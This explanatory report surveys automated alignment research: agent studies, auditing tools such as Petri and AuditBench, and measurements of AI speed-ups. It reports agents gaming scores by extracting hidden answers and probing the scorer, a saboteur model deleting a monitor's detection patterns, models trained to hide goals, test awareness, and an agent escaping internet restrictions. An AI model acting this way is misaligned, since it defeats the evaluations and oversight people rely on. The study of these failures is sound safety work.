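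The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. On maths, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the student to choose that answer. On code, the student was supposed to judge whether a program was correct, but agents ran the program and read off the result. Some trained the same model from many random starting points and kept the one that happened to score best.

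Agents extracted hidden answers from the scoring server. An agent changed its prediction for one test example, kept the rest the same, and checked which prediction scored higher.

Wen and colleagues had predicted none of these tricks. They disqualified the entries they caught and patched the environment, but the agents found new tricks. Capping submissions helped only when agents were limited to about ten over hundreds of hours of work. The researchers therefore expect the main difficulty in alignment research to move from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can't game.

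Anthropic had chosen a problem with a single clear score, and it says most alignment problems are less neat. It also had a longer-term reason: if agents found a weak-to-strong method that worked in general, the company could use it to train agents on tasks that can't be scored automatically, such as deciding the scope of a research project. The failure to transfer to Sonnet 4 suggests that such a method is still some way off.

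### Agents against ten alignment failures

In August 2026 Anthropic published a study in which AI agents tried to reduce ten failures that a deployed model might plausibly show. Besides sycophancy, the failures included deception, power seeking, privacy violations, inventing facts, and obeying malicious instructions hidden in a document. For each one, agents trained a small open model to score better on several benchmarks.

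The researchers kept one benchmark hidden for each failure. For all ten failures, the method that scored best on the visible benchmarks also beat the untrained model on the hidden one. Methods the researchers chose for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. Almost all the results held up in open-ended audits, in which another AI invented new situations to provoke the failure. When agents trained against only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over.

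These transfer results are better than the spring study's, but the target models were very small by commercial standards. To get closer to real use, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. This reversed the usual arrangement and came closer to OpenAI's 2023 plan to use one AI to align a stronger one. The early version had received some alignment training, but not most of Anthropic's usual programme.

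In around 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data. The best set, with about 2,400 examples, raised the model's score on an alignment audit to 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the released Opus 4.8 after the full programme. However, Sonnet 5 had used the same kind of audit to choose between its attempts, so the 65 per cent lacks independent support, unlike the results of the smaller experiments, which were checked on hidden benchmarks.

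#### The comparison with 28 researchers

Anthropic also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety, each of whom had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They could spend up to eight hours developing a method. Their ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method did better than theirs on all seven. On average, the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours.

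Anthropic does not treat this as a direct comparison, mainly because the human researchers never saw how their ideas performed and so couldn't improve them. The agents learned from every attempt, and their result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods. If scores vary by chance, the best of 150 will look better than it is. The human participants may also not have been the strongest people in the field, since researchers at leading companies have more resources and stronger incentives.

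The human ideas also often broke a rule against damaging the model's other abilities. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both followed the rule and scored above zero. A researcher who learned that her method had damaged the model's maths could have adjusted it and tried again. A fairer contest would give people the same feedback and as many attempts as time allowed.

Anthropic ran a separate test that is more informative about what people contribute. It compared 30 runs that started from the human ideas with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and the two groups did about equally well. Giving five agents different human ideas didn't help either, although different starting points had helped a lot in the spring. This may be because the August agents had a survey of earlier methods to read, which already gave them a range of ideas. In both studies, people had done much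 of the hardest work in advance by choosing the problem and the measures of success.

#### Cheating and side effects

The August experiment closed some loopholes that agents had exploited in the spring. Agents never saw the test examples, and a monitoring model checked their code for banned data and shortcuts before each training run. Only one of the methods still flagged for cheating reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky resubmission. That method was already effective, and Anthropic did not report it as a winner. The company warns that a more determined agent might tamper with the scoring or choose its runs more carefully.

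To limit side effects, Anthropic rejected methods that clearly damaged general knowledge, maths or the ability to follow instructions, but its tests were so small that a model's score could fall by about 11 points before the method was rejected. Scores for following instructions fell after all ten reported methods, by between 9.5 and 12 points in five cases. Each fall was small enough to be chance, but falls in all ten suggest a real decline. The agents may have made some models safer partly by making them less useful.

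Anthropic also cautions that agents can't work towards a benchmark for a failure nobody has noticed. Some failures may appear only after a model has worked for days, in which case agents couldn't try hundreds of fixes in a weekend. Alignment could then keep improving but still fall behind capabilities.

### How the companies now describe automated research

In 2023 OpenAI set out to build an automated alignment researcher. Its main target is now a more general automated AI researcher by March 2028. In its September report on research acceleration, OpenAI says this system should advance both deep learning and alignment under human supervision, and that it "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher".

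This makes Leike's old worry about the balance between capabilities and alignment research more pressing. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, also expects automation to favour capabilities, where feedback is easier to get. If he is right, a general research system will do more for capabilities than for alignment unless OpenAI gives alignment more of the system's time. The dispute over the 20 per cent shows why such a promise would need clear numbers and a schedule.

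Lermen also doubts that people could supervise so much research. He estimates that each day 10,000 agents would produce about a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), while 1,000 people reading full time could read about 100 million words. People wouldn't have to read all of it, though. Anthropic's August agents wrote a short paper on each of their 1,601 methods, and a small team could read those. Such papers are useful only if they describe the work accurately, so Anthropic had a second monitor compare each one with its code, which means people would depend on that monitor as well.

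OpenAI presents its target with some reservations. The September report says the company should not necessarily pursue rapid self-improvement, despite the possible benefits for alignment. In *An Alien Mind*, published the same day, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), called for stronger safeguards and international coordination. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Pachocki also hopes for a slowdown.

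*Putting up Bumpers*, a 2025 essay by an Anthropic researcher, is the company's fullest account of how to trust the first automated researchers. It starts from the expectation that models may be able to do much of AI research within a couple of years. Those models would also carry out the first alignment projects that people depend on. If they were misaligned, Anthropic would have to either do without its best tools or risk sabotage of the work.

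According to the essay, probably no one will understand alignment well enough in time to prove such a model safe. The essay recommends building many largely separate ways to catch a misaligned one, like the bumpers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. Researchers train a model and audit it with several methods. If they find a warning sign, they look for the cause, go back to an earlier stage of training and try again. They keep watching the model after release.

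This approach becomes riskier the more it is used, because each time researchers retrain a model until the warnings stop, they may be selecting for one that is good at avoiding the tests. The essay suggests that a developer with excellent versions of all the listed tests might run thousands of rounds without weakening them much, while one with only two or three tests could fail after a few rounds. It also predicts that the approach will stop working for systems well beyond human level, with the hope that automated researchers will have found better methods by then.

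Anthropic says this thinking had already shaped major parts of its safety research, and that it was hiring for several teams, two of them new, to do the work. This is a second clear case of a company reorganising because it expected automation. Anthropic's new teams were meant to help catch an automated researcher if it turned out to be misaligned, whereas OpenAI had created a team to build such a researcher.

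The two 2026 studies also describe how to divide work between people and agents. Wen and colleagues want to hand well-specified problems to agents so that people can work on vaguer and riskier ones. In the August study, people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine the results. If that arrangement lasts, Anthropic will need skill in designing evaluations more than skill in inventing training methods.

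Google DeepMind's 2025 safety agenda gives AI an important role in supervising other AI. As Lermen describes it, cheap monitoring models would check other systems' work and pass uncertain cases to more capable monitors. This resembles the first part of the Superalignment plan more than its final goal, because the AI helps people judge work instead of doing the research. The company's slow progress on debate, another way for AI to help people judge AI, suggests that even this first part may take a lot of human effort.

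Critics doubt that any of this amounts to a plan for superintelligence. Zvi, in *AI #196*, reports that in November many people accused Anthropic of planning to hand power to AI systems, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied at length. Zvi thinks Anthropic has no plan at all. The bumpers essay gives both sides some support, because it describes in detail how to catch a misaligned system at about human level but relies on automated researchers to find methods that don't exist yet for more capable systems.

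### The autumn pauses

In late September OpenAI said it would pause training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models after an agent got round restrictions on its internet access, the Press Trust of India reported. Research agents can't work without tools, so the pause would also have stopped automated safety work that ran on those models, though researchers could have continued with weaker ones. Anthropic's August study shows that some useful alignment research needs only small open models as subjects, but the agents in the study ran on one of the company's strongest models.

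Any interruption at OpenAI was probably short for researchers as a whole. In its November report, OpenAI says the median researcher's daily use of coding agents, measured at list prices, was 62 per cent higher in October than in September. By the week of Anthropic's IPO in November, Zvi was reporting two new OpenAI models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. This is weak evidence about safety researchers in particular, because the usage figure covers all of OpenAI's researchers and could have risen even if one team lost several weeks of work.

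Up to September, safety and alignment work also grew more in absolute terms than any other major research area at OpenAI. At least for now, the company is adding human safety researchers while it builds the system that it expects will do some of their work.

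## Tools built to assist alignment researchers

Most alignment researchers work outside the companies that are building automated researchers. They use separate tools that each automate one step of a project, such as finding earlier papers, explaining part of a model or testing how it behaves. Safety researchers built some of these tools for their own use, and the rest are general products.

### Reading and generating ideas

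Literature assistants search for papers and summarise them. Elicit was one of the first to use language models. It started at Ought, a non-profit that worked on alignment, and became a product for researchers in any field. General-purpose agents can now do this work too. For example, they wrote the survey of earlier methods for Anthropic's August study.

Nicholas Kees and a pseudonymous researcher called janus proposed Cyborgism, an agenda for using language models to generate ideas, in early 2023. They thought that training AI systems to act as independent research assistants was dangerous, and wanted people to keep directing the research. A person has a language model continue a text in several ways, keeps the one worth pursuing, edits it and asks for more. *The Compleat Cybornaut*, a guide from May 2023, describes this as using the model's general intelligence while a human stays in control.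 Participants in two training programmes, AI Safety Camp and SERI MATS, worked on the agenda that year.

The method can go only as fast as the person can read and choose, so a model that writes ten times as much doesn't produce ten times as much research. How much control the person has is also debatable, since she chooses among options that the model wrote. The companies have mostly built agents that work for hours unattended instead.

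### Explaining a model's internal parts

Interpretability is the study of a model's internal workings. A language model contains many thousands of neurons, small units that respond with varying strength to each word the model reads. Researchers used to work out what a neuron responds to by looking through examples by hand, which is impractical for a large model.

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to explain neurons in GPT-2, an older and much smaller model. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes three steps. GPT-4 first reads passages of text marked with a neuron's responses and writes a short explanation. It then uses the explanation to guess how the neuron would respond to each word of a text. Finally, the system scores the explanation by how well the guesses match the real responses.

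Suppose a neuron responds to "winter" and "July", and GPT-4 proposes the explanation "words for times of year". The score rises if the neuron also responds to "autumn", as that explanation predicts, and falls if it also responds to "coat".

OpenAI published explanations for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. Just over 1,000 of the explanations, about one in 300, scored 0.8 or more, meaning they accounted for most of what made the neuron respond strongly. OpenAI suggested several reasons for the poor scores. A neuron may respond to several unrelated things, so no short phrase describes it, or to something people have no word for. GPT-4 also wrote worse explanations than people did, and the method worked less well on larger models.

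Even a high score showed only which words activated a neuron. A neuron that responds to full stops might cause the model to capitalise the next word or help it count sentences, and the score would be the same in either case. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested such explanations by intervening on the neurons, and found that even the most confident ones had little or no causal force.

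OpenAI presented the system as part of its plan to automate alignment research, and expected the explanations to improve as models did. This makes it an early example of a tool built because people expected automation.

Newer interpretability agents also run experiments. The one in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) looks for patterns in a model's activity, explains them, then tests and revises its explanations. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) measured how well an agent can do this for circuits, which are groups of components inside a model that together carry out one task. The study used 84 small models that imitate short computer programs for jobs such as sorting and counting, so the right answers were known.

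The agent HYVE studies one component at a time. It records how the component behaves on sample inputs and proposes a role for it. Then it writes code to interfere with the component, for example by switching it off, and checks whether the output changes as it should if the component has that role. If it doesn't, HYVE proposes another role.

With the best underlying model for each measure, HYVE chose the right one of five role labels for 79 per cent of components, though always choosing the most common label would have scored 44 per cent. It correctly described what the whole circuit did in 83 per cent of cases. Its best average score for describing each component's role in words was 0.59 out of 1. The stronger models usually proposed sensible roles but then failed at the testing stage, where they planned incomplete tests or wrote code that didn't run. HYVE also started with a circuit that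 somebody else had located.

It's harder to judge such agents on ordinary models, where nobody knows the right answer for certain. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) compared an agent's explanations with those in six published human analyses. The agent designed its own experiments and made about 14 tool calls per component. It did about as well as the same model answering in one go from a fixed set of results.

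The model had apparently memorised at least one of the published analyses, which would make the agent look better than it was. Some of the human answers were also doubtful. One earlier paper described a component as attending to the previous word, but in a wider test it attended most to that word only 42 per cent of the time, so an agent that correctly reported this would have lost marks.

### A Petri audit, step by step

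Tools for testing behaviour are further along. In July 2025, *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described three agents that Anthropic had built. One investigated a model that researchers had trained to hide a goal. It found the goal in 13 per cent of attempts, and in 42 per cent when many copies pooled their findings. Another wrote tests for behaviours researchers had named, and in 88 per cent of its runs the tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The third held hundreds of conversations at once to look for worrying behaviour. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, but only by producing many transcripts for people to read.

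Anthropic released a tool of this last kind, Petri, in October 2025. The flattery project left open whether a model that gives in on geography would also tell an engineer that his unsafe design is sound, and Petri is well suited to testing this.

The researcher begins with a seed instruction, a paragraph of ordinary English that describes a scenario. It might say that the user is an experienced engineer who wants approval for a footbridge, that his calculations leave out the wind, and that he gets impatient when questioned. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) recommends this much detail because models are poor at inventing realistic scenarios but good at writing variations on one.

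An auditor model turns the paragraph into a conversation with the target, the model under test. It writes the engineer's messages and the target's background instructions, and makes up the results of any tools the target uses, such as the contents of a file. If the target refuses to approve the bridge, the auditor can roll the conversation back and try a different approach. The default limit is 30 turns, according to the current documentation, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*.

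A judge model then reads the transcript and scores it from 1 to 10 on up to 38 dimensions, including unprompted sycophancy. It has to quote the relevant passages before writing a summary. Anthropic found that this order made the judge much less likely to invent details.

The researcher sorts the transcripts by score and reads the worst ones. If she finds that the target approved the bridge only after the auditor had pressed it for ten messages, she would rewrite the seed and run it again. Anthropic used Petri to rebuild in about 15 minutes a test that had originally taken more than an afternoon, though by then its researchers knew what the test should look like.

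According to Anthropic, it has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute relies on it heavily to test whether models would sabotage AI research. Research agents also depend on it. The August study by Chen and colleagues used Petri for its open-ended audits, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as both auditor and judge.

### How much the audits catch

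The most realistic test of Anthropic's own auditing was a blind trial, described in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman et al., 2026). The researchers trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two harmless ones. One saboteur, when asked to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, stopped the crashes by deleting the patterns the monitor was supposed to detect. Anthropic's internal version of Petri held about 2,100 conversations with the models, and Bowman, who does the same job in the company's real audits, had two hours to identify the saboteurs.

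He got all five right. The automated report and scores alone exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The judge had noticed sabotage in individual transcripts of the other two, but averaging the scores hid the evidence. If ten transcripts out of 2,100 score 10 for sabotage and the rest score 2, the average is 2.04. The harmless models also misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do, which made the saboteurs harder to pick out, but the saboteurs made no attempt to hide.

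*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used harder targets. The team trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests, and trained them not to admit it. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour, succeeding if any one was correct. Using only ordinary chat, it succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time.

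When the agent could also read summaries of Petri conversations, its success rate fell to 30.9 per cent. Petri's stock scenarios at the time mostly gave models chances for dramatic sabotage, and the agent pursued those leads instead of exploring on its own. The summaries did help the agent catch models that deferred to users who were wrong, which it did in 41 of 64 runs with the summaries and 17 without them. Petri is therefore more useful to a researcher studying that kind of deference than to one who doesn't know what to look for.

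The best tool had the target model continue raw text outside the usual chat format, where it may reveal things it was trained to hide. Agents left to use this tool on their own did no better than with chat alone, and in two-thirds of runs they never used it. When a helper model wrote a varied set of prompts for them, their success rate rose to 58 per cent. But on the models best trained to keep their secret, no tool beat plain chat by more than about two percentage points.

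*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for safety, suggests that a model should find it hard to hide deception from an agent skilled with many analysis tools. The AuditBench results don't support this yet. Tools that read or alter the target's internal activity helped the agent somewhat with the easier models and slightly hindered it with those trained hardest against confessing. Haiku is one of Anthropic's smaller models, so a stronger agent might use the tools better.

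#### When the target can tell it is a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, and early Petri conversations were easy to recognise as tests. Anthropic found that the auditor used the word "curious" 233 times as often as real users did. Some scenarios also included dates from before the target model's training had ended.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added more carefully written seeds and a filter that sends implausible messages back to the auditor for rewriting. Together, these changes produced a median drop of 47 per cent in the rate at which Claude models showed awareness of being tested. They also made the temptations in each scenario less obvious. Some targets missed them, so a low score can mean that the target did not notice its chance to misbehave.

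A later add-on, described in Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish*, runs the target inside a real coding product such as Claude Code, with its real instructions and tools. Researchers measure realism by showing a judge model one test transcript and one real one and counting how often it mistakes the test for the real one. Anthropic considers this more reliable than asking a model afterwards whether a transcript looks real. But *Measuring eval awareness* found that the order of the two transcripts affects the answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mistook the test for the real transcript 30 to 43 percentage points more often when the test came second. With Claude Opus 4.5, a better judge, the difference was 7 to 9 points.

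Judge models have other biases. For example, GPT-5 scored OpenAI's models as less misaligned than other judges did. Anthropic recommends that users read a sample of transcripts before trusting the scores.

### Reading transcripts and sharing tests

Agents produce more transcripts than anyone can read, so researchers search and label them with software such as Scout, from the evaluation non-profit Meridian Labs. Many labels come from simple rules, and *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) examines how these go wrong. In a set of 840 chemistry transcripts, one model left out the required answer line 25 times, but in 17 of those it gave the correct value in ordinary prose. A rule that checks only the answer line would count those 17 as failures. The detector also could not record one behaviour that made up between 10 and 85 per cent of the relevant events, depending on the case.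 Rerunning one model under identical settings changed whether it got the answer right on 8 per cent of questions, so a small difference between two single runs may be due to chance.

Shared libraries save each team from writing its own test software. The most important is Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute built to run evaluations on models from many companies. Petri, which Anthropic built to audit models, runs on Inspect and comes with more than 170 seed instructions that describe scenarios to test. Anthropic has since handed Petri to Meridian Labs so that people outside the company would see its results as neutral.

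### Special tools or general products

Safety researchers also use general coding agents every day. For example, Petri's developers had Claude Code count the auditor's overused words. Most of the specialized tools depend on general-purpose products too.

| Tool | What was made for safety research | General products it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Petri | Scenarios, instructions for the auditor, scoring scales | Commercial models as auditor and judge |
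| AuditBench | Models with known hidden behaviours, auditing tools | Claude Haiku 4.5 and Anthropic's kit for building agents |
| HYVE | Labelled circuits, the routine for testing them | Commercial models and a standard agent framework |
| Inspect | The framework itself | The models under test |
| Claude Code | Nothing | The whole product |

A funder deciding whether to pay for a specialised tool could first ask which column the money would go into. Better general models will improve everything in the last column without a grant, and may replace some of what is in the middle column. The helper that raised AuditBench's success rate to 58 per cent did work that the agent had neglected, and Sheshadri and colleagues think such help may matter less as agents improve. The agent that Haklay and colleagues built did no better than a single detailed prompt, which is another reason to be wary of paying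 for elaborate workflows.

Test material should stay useful for longer than auditing agents. Researchers will still need models whose hidden behaviour is known to check whether a more capable agent's audits work, and companies have less commercial reason to make these models than to improve their agents. Test scenarios go out of date sooner than these models, because the models being tested change and may learn to recognise them, so a grant for a scenario library should include money to update it.

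Short-lived tools can still be worth funding if enough people use them. Suppose a tool takes one person a year to build and saves 40 researchers an hour a week each. That is about one full-time job, so the tool takes a year to save as much labour as went into building it. If a general agent can do the same work after six months, the tool will have saved only half that labour. With 200 users, it would have saved all of it in about ten weeks. A funder can easily check whether an agent can already do the work by asking the applicant to try the task first with an ordinary coding agent that has the same data and access.

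The blind trial suggests that the money could also pay for experts to read transcripts. The audit caught all three saboteurs because an expert spent two hours doing this, and a small organisation with Petri but no such expert would probably have missed two of them.

### Do the tools also speed up capabilities research?

Kees and janus acknowledged in 2023 that their agenda might do harm by accelerating AI research in general. A better way to think with a language model helps any researcher, and capabilities researchers are more numerous and have more computing power than alignment researchers. The same concern applies to literature assistants and coding agents, and to Inspect, which can test capabilities as easily as safety.

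One reply is to choose tools that help alignment more than anything else, which was the aim of Cyborgism. A set of models with hidden loyalties plausibly does this, but it's less clear that audits of everyday behaviour do. For example, one behaviour in AuditBench is writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. A company that can detect this more easily can sell a better coding model, and the profits may pay for capabilities research. The company also gets a more honest model, so the audit may still be worth having.

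The other reply is that capabilities researchers don't need the help. This was a weak reply in 2023, when few people knew how to get useful research out of a language model. It is much stronger now that AI companies give their staff better coding agents than a small non-profit could build. But it also weakens the case for funding a general research assistant for alignment, because a tool that adds little to what capabilities researchers already have will also add little for safety researchers who can buy the same products. The reply best supports building tools for people who lack that access, such as academics who can't afford the leading models, though a grant to cover their subscriptions might do as much good.

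## How much AI assistance speeds up safety research

AI probably helps safety researchers get more done, but nobody outside the AI companies appears to have measured how much. The best experiments timed software developers, and most of the large figures come from AI companies or from people estimating their own productivity. The figures range from a 19 per cent slowdown to an eightfold increase, partly because they describe different things.

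### Four meanings of a speed-up

Take the researcher who wants to know why a model flatters its users. Suppose her project takes ten weeks without AI. She spends six weeks writing code and running experiments, and four choosing the question, designing the test and interpreting the results. With an agent she does the six weeks' work five times as fast, in 1.2 weeks. The other four weeks stay as they were, so the project takes 5.2 weeks and she is about 1.9 times as fast overall. If AI speeds up a share p of the work by a factor s, then

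overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Even an infinitely fast agent would make her only 2.5 times as fast, because the four weeks of work it doesn't speed up would remain. If she needs an extra week per project to check the agent's code, her speedup falls from 1.9 times to 1.6 times.

Useful findings may increase more slowly than finished projects. Suppose AI assistance lets a researcher complete ten projects in 52 working weeks instead of about five, and half of her earlier projects produced a finding that held up and that others could use. She probably tried her best ideas first, so perhaps only four of the ten will produce such a finding. If the company whose models she studies has time to act on only one of her findings a year, her faster work doesn't reduce risk any further.

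| Quantity | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on coding and experiments, per project | 6 weeks | 1.2 weeks | 5 |
| Output per researcher, in projects a year | 5.2 | 10 | 1.9 |
| Useful findings a year | 2.6 | 4 | 1.5 |
| Risk reduced, in findings the company acts on each year | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Only the second row shows uplift as defined earlier. AI tools could even increase risk if they also speed up capabilities research. If they halve the time until dangerous systems arrive, she produces four findings a year for half as long, and ends up with about three-quarters as many as she would have without AI.

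People also change what they work on when AI speeds up some tasks, which makes "time saved" ambiguous. In a note on measuring productivity, METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who spends half of an eight-hour day writing documents and half making code changes, at an hour each. AI halves the time for a code change, and he now produces four documents and eight code changes a day. His old day's work would take six hours with AI instead of eight, a gain of a third, but his new day's work would have taken twelve hours without AI, a gain of a half. Under METR's simplifying assumptions, the true gain in value lies between the two.

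The gap between the time AI appears to save and the value of the work widens when a task takes very little effort. METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for something people do only because AI has made it easy. A researcher may be right that her new data dashboard would have taken a week to build by hand, but still have gained very little from it.

### Trials with experienced developers

The strongest experiment is METR's randomised trial from the first half of 2025, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The trial followed 16 developers through 246 real tasks of about two hours each. They worked on large open-source projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. The developers listed their tasks in advance, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for each one.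 When allowed AI, most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI features, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent and afterwards believed it had saved them 20 per cent, but the tasks took 19 per cent longer when developers could use AI. Outside experts had predicted larger reductions, with economists expecting 39 per cent and machine-learning researchers 38 per cent. The size of the slowdown is uncertain, since the confidence interval ran from 2 to 39 per cent.

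The slowdown is probably weak evidence about safety research in late 2026. The developers knew their code extremely well and had to meet high standards, whereas safety researchers often write short-lived code for a single experiment. Fewer than half of the developers had used Cursor before, and the models were much weaker than today's. The misjudgement is more worrying because much of the later evidence consists of people's own estimates, and these developers were wrong about whether AI had helped even though they had just done the work.

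METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. In its February update, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut task times by 18 per cent for the returning developers and by 4 per cent for the new ones. Both confidence intervals included a small slowdown. METR considers the results unreliable, mainly because some developers declined to take part rather than do half their work without AI, and 30 to 50 per cent of those surveyed said they had held back tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made both problems worse.

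A trial can greatly understate the time AI saves if developers leave out the tasks where it helps most. Suppose a developer has ten two-hour tasks on which AI saves 10 per cent, and one task that would take him 20 hours alone and two hours with AI. If he submits only the ten small tasks, the trial records a saving of 10 per cent, even though AI would have cut his total time from 40 hours to 20. But if he would never have spent 20 hours on the big task without AI, the 50 per cent saving exaggerates what he gained. So although METR thinks its estimate is probably a lower bound on the time saved, even a perfect measurement of time would leave the gain in value uncertain.

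Developers who ran several agents at once also struggled to say how long a task had taken, because they did other work while they waited. Both problems would probably be at least as bad in a trial of safety researchers who use agents all day.

Timing tasks can also miss improvements in quality. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) compared people doing four workplace tasks with and without AI. Those with AI scored 25 per cent more points on average, but the time they took did not differ by a statistically significant amount.

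### What technical and safety staff report

Surveys are cheaper than trials and can include people who would refuse to work without AI. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including 71 researchers, 129 academics and PhD students, and 87 software engineers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR also asked, in three different ways, how much more valuable their work was with AI, and the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times. One would expect value to rise less than speed if people spend some of the saved time on less important tasks.

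Respondents also recalled that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR's first trial was measuring a slowdown. The trial involved different people doing different work, so it doesn't prove the respondents wrong. Seven respondents gave figures of ten times or more on at least two of the value questions. METR could look at public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

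The sample is also far from representative. METR recruited many people through its own staff's networks, and only about 2 per cent of those it emailed responded.

METR's employees, the one group in the survey that clearly works on AI safety, reported the smallest gains. They may have corrected for the tendency to overestimate gains that METR's earlier trial had revealed, overcorrected for it, or had tasks that AI helps with less. METR weakly favours the first explanation, which would mean the other groups' answers are too high.

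In a separate analysis from January, METR (2026) used records of Claude Code sessions to estimate that seven technical staff members completed the tasks they gave the agent between 1.5 and 13 times faster. METR treats these figures as a soft upper limit on the true gain because they cover only tasks for which people chose to use the agent.

Staff at AI companies report larger gains. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a March 2026 poll of 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that Claude Mythos Preview gave them four times the output they would have had without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. The last condition is meant to exclude work that people take on only because they have AI, but METR suspects that people answering Anthropic's surveys may count it regardless. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. In its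 review of the company's February risk report, METR also said that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers from surveys like these.

Neither the METR survey nor the Anthropic poll gives a separate figure for alignment researchers. METR's range of 1.4 to 2 times could serve as a rough guess, but it comes from self-reports by people who mostly do other work.

### Agents on unpublished research questions

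*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on whole research projects, which none of these surveys or trials did. It gave them the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but were not yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One paper, with co-authors from UK AISI, studied the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about detecting when the kind of data given to a model built for tables has changed.

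For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and a compute budget. One of the original authors then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired crashing machines. The researchers stepped in only to fix a software bug, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made a forecast had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

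The reviewers nevertheless rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with sensible hypotheses, similar to the authors' first ideas, but dropped the ambitious ones after tests too small to show whether they were right. The agent studying personas had planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods, but it stopped exploring after five hours, having seen some positive results from the first. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents usually responded by adding caveats to their claims when they should have redesigned the experiments. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

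Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written what they were reading. They had also spent months on their own answers, which may have made them less open to a different approach. But Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures.

The experiment shows that the agents couldn't replace these researchers, but it provides much less evidence about how much the agents could speed up the researchers' work. A researcher who had looked in after five hours might have sent the agent back to compare the other two methods, and the engineering would still have taken almost none of her time. If engineering takes 60 per cent of a project, Amdahl's law limits her speed-up to 2.5 times, and any time she spent supervising would reduce it.

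Further speed-ups would take agents with better judgement. Anthropic has some evidence that models' judgement is improving. It collected 129 moments at which its researchers had made a poor choice in a session with Claude, and had various models propose a next step. A separate Claude, shown how the session had ended, rated the model's suggestion above the human's choice 51 per cent of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64 per cent for Mythos Preview in April. At 127 other moments, when the human had made a good choice, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20 per cent of the time. The models may therefore be more useful for correcting a session that is going badly than for directing a whole session.

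### The companies' own measurements

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition includes no minimum success rate. OpenAI found that its agents' success rates generally rose between January and July. But in the six months before the announcement, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks.

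OpenAI also reported that its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, whether or not the agent succeeds, so the figure measures how much agents run, not what they achieve. Researchers were running more experiments than ever, but they also had much more computing power than in 2025. OpenAI acknowledges that research as a whole probably won't speed up as much as these figures suggest, and that high-level planning was still a minimal share of what agents produced.

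Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures how much of the company's AI research and development Claude carries out, using a scale designed by the research organisation Epoch AI. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, the scale runs from no AI involvement at level 0 to full autonomy at level 5. At level 3, AI "collaborates" by doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, it "leads" by completing most of the task from a high-level prompt under human supervision. In August, Claude led 26 per cent of the work, up from less than 1 per cent in February, and at least collaborated on more than 90 per cent. It did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

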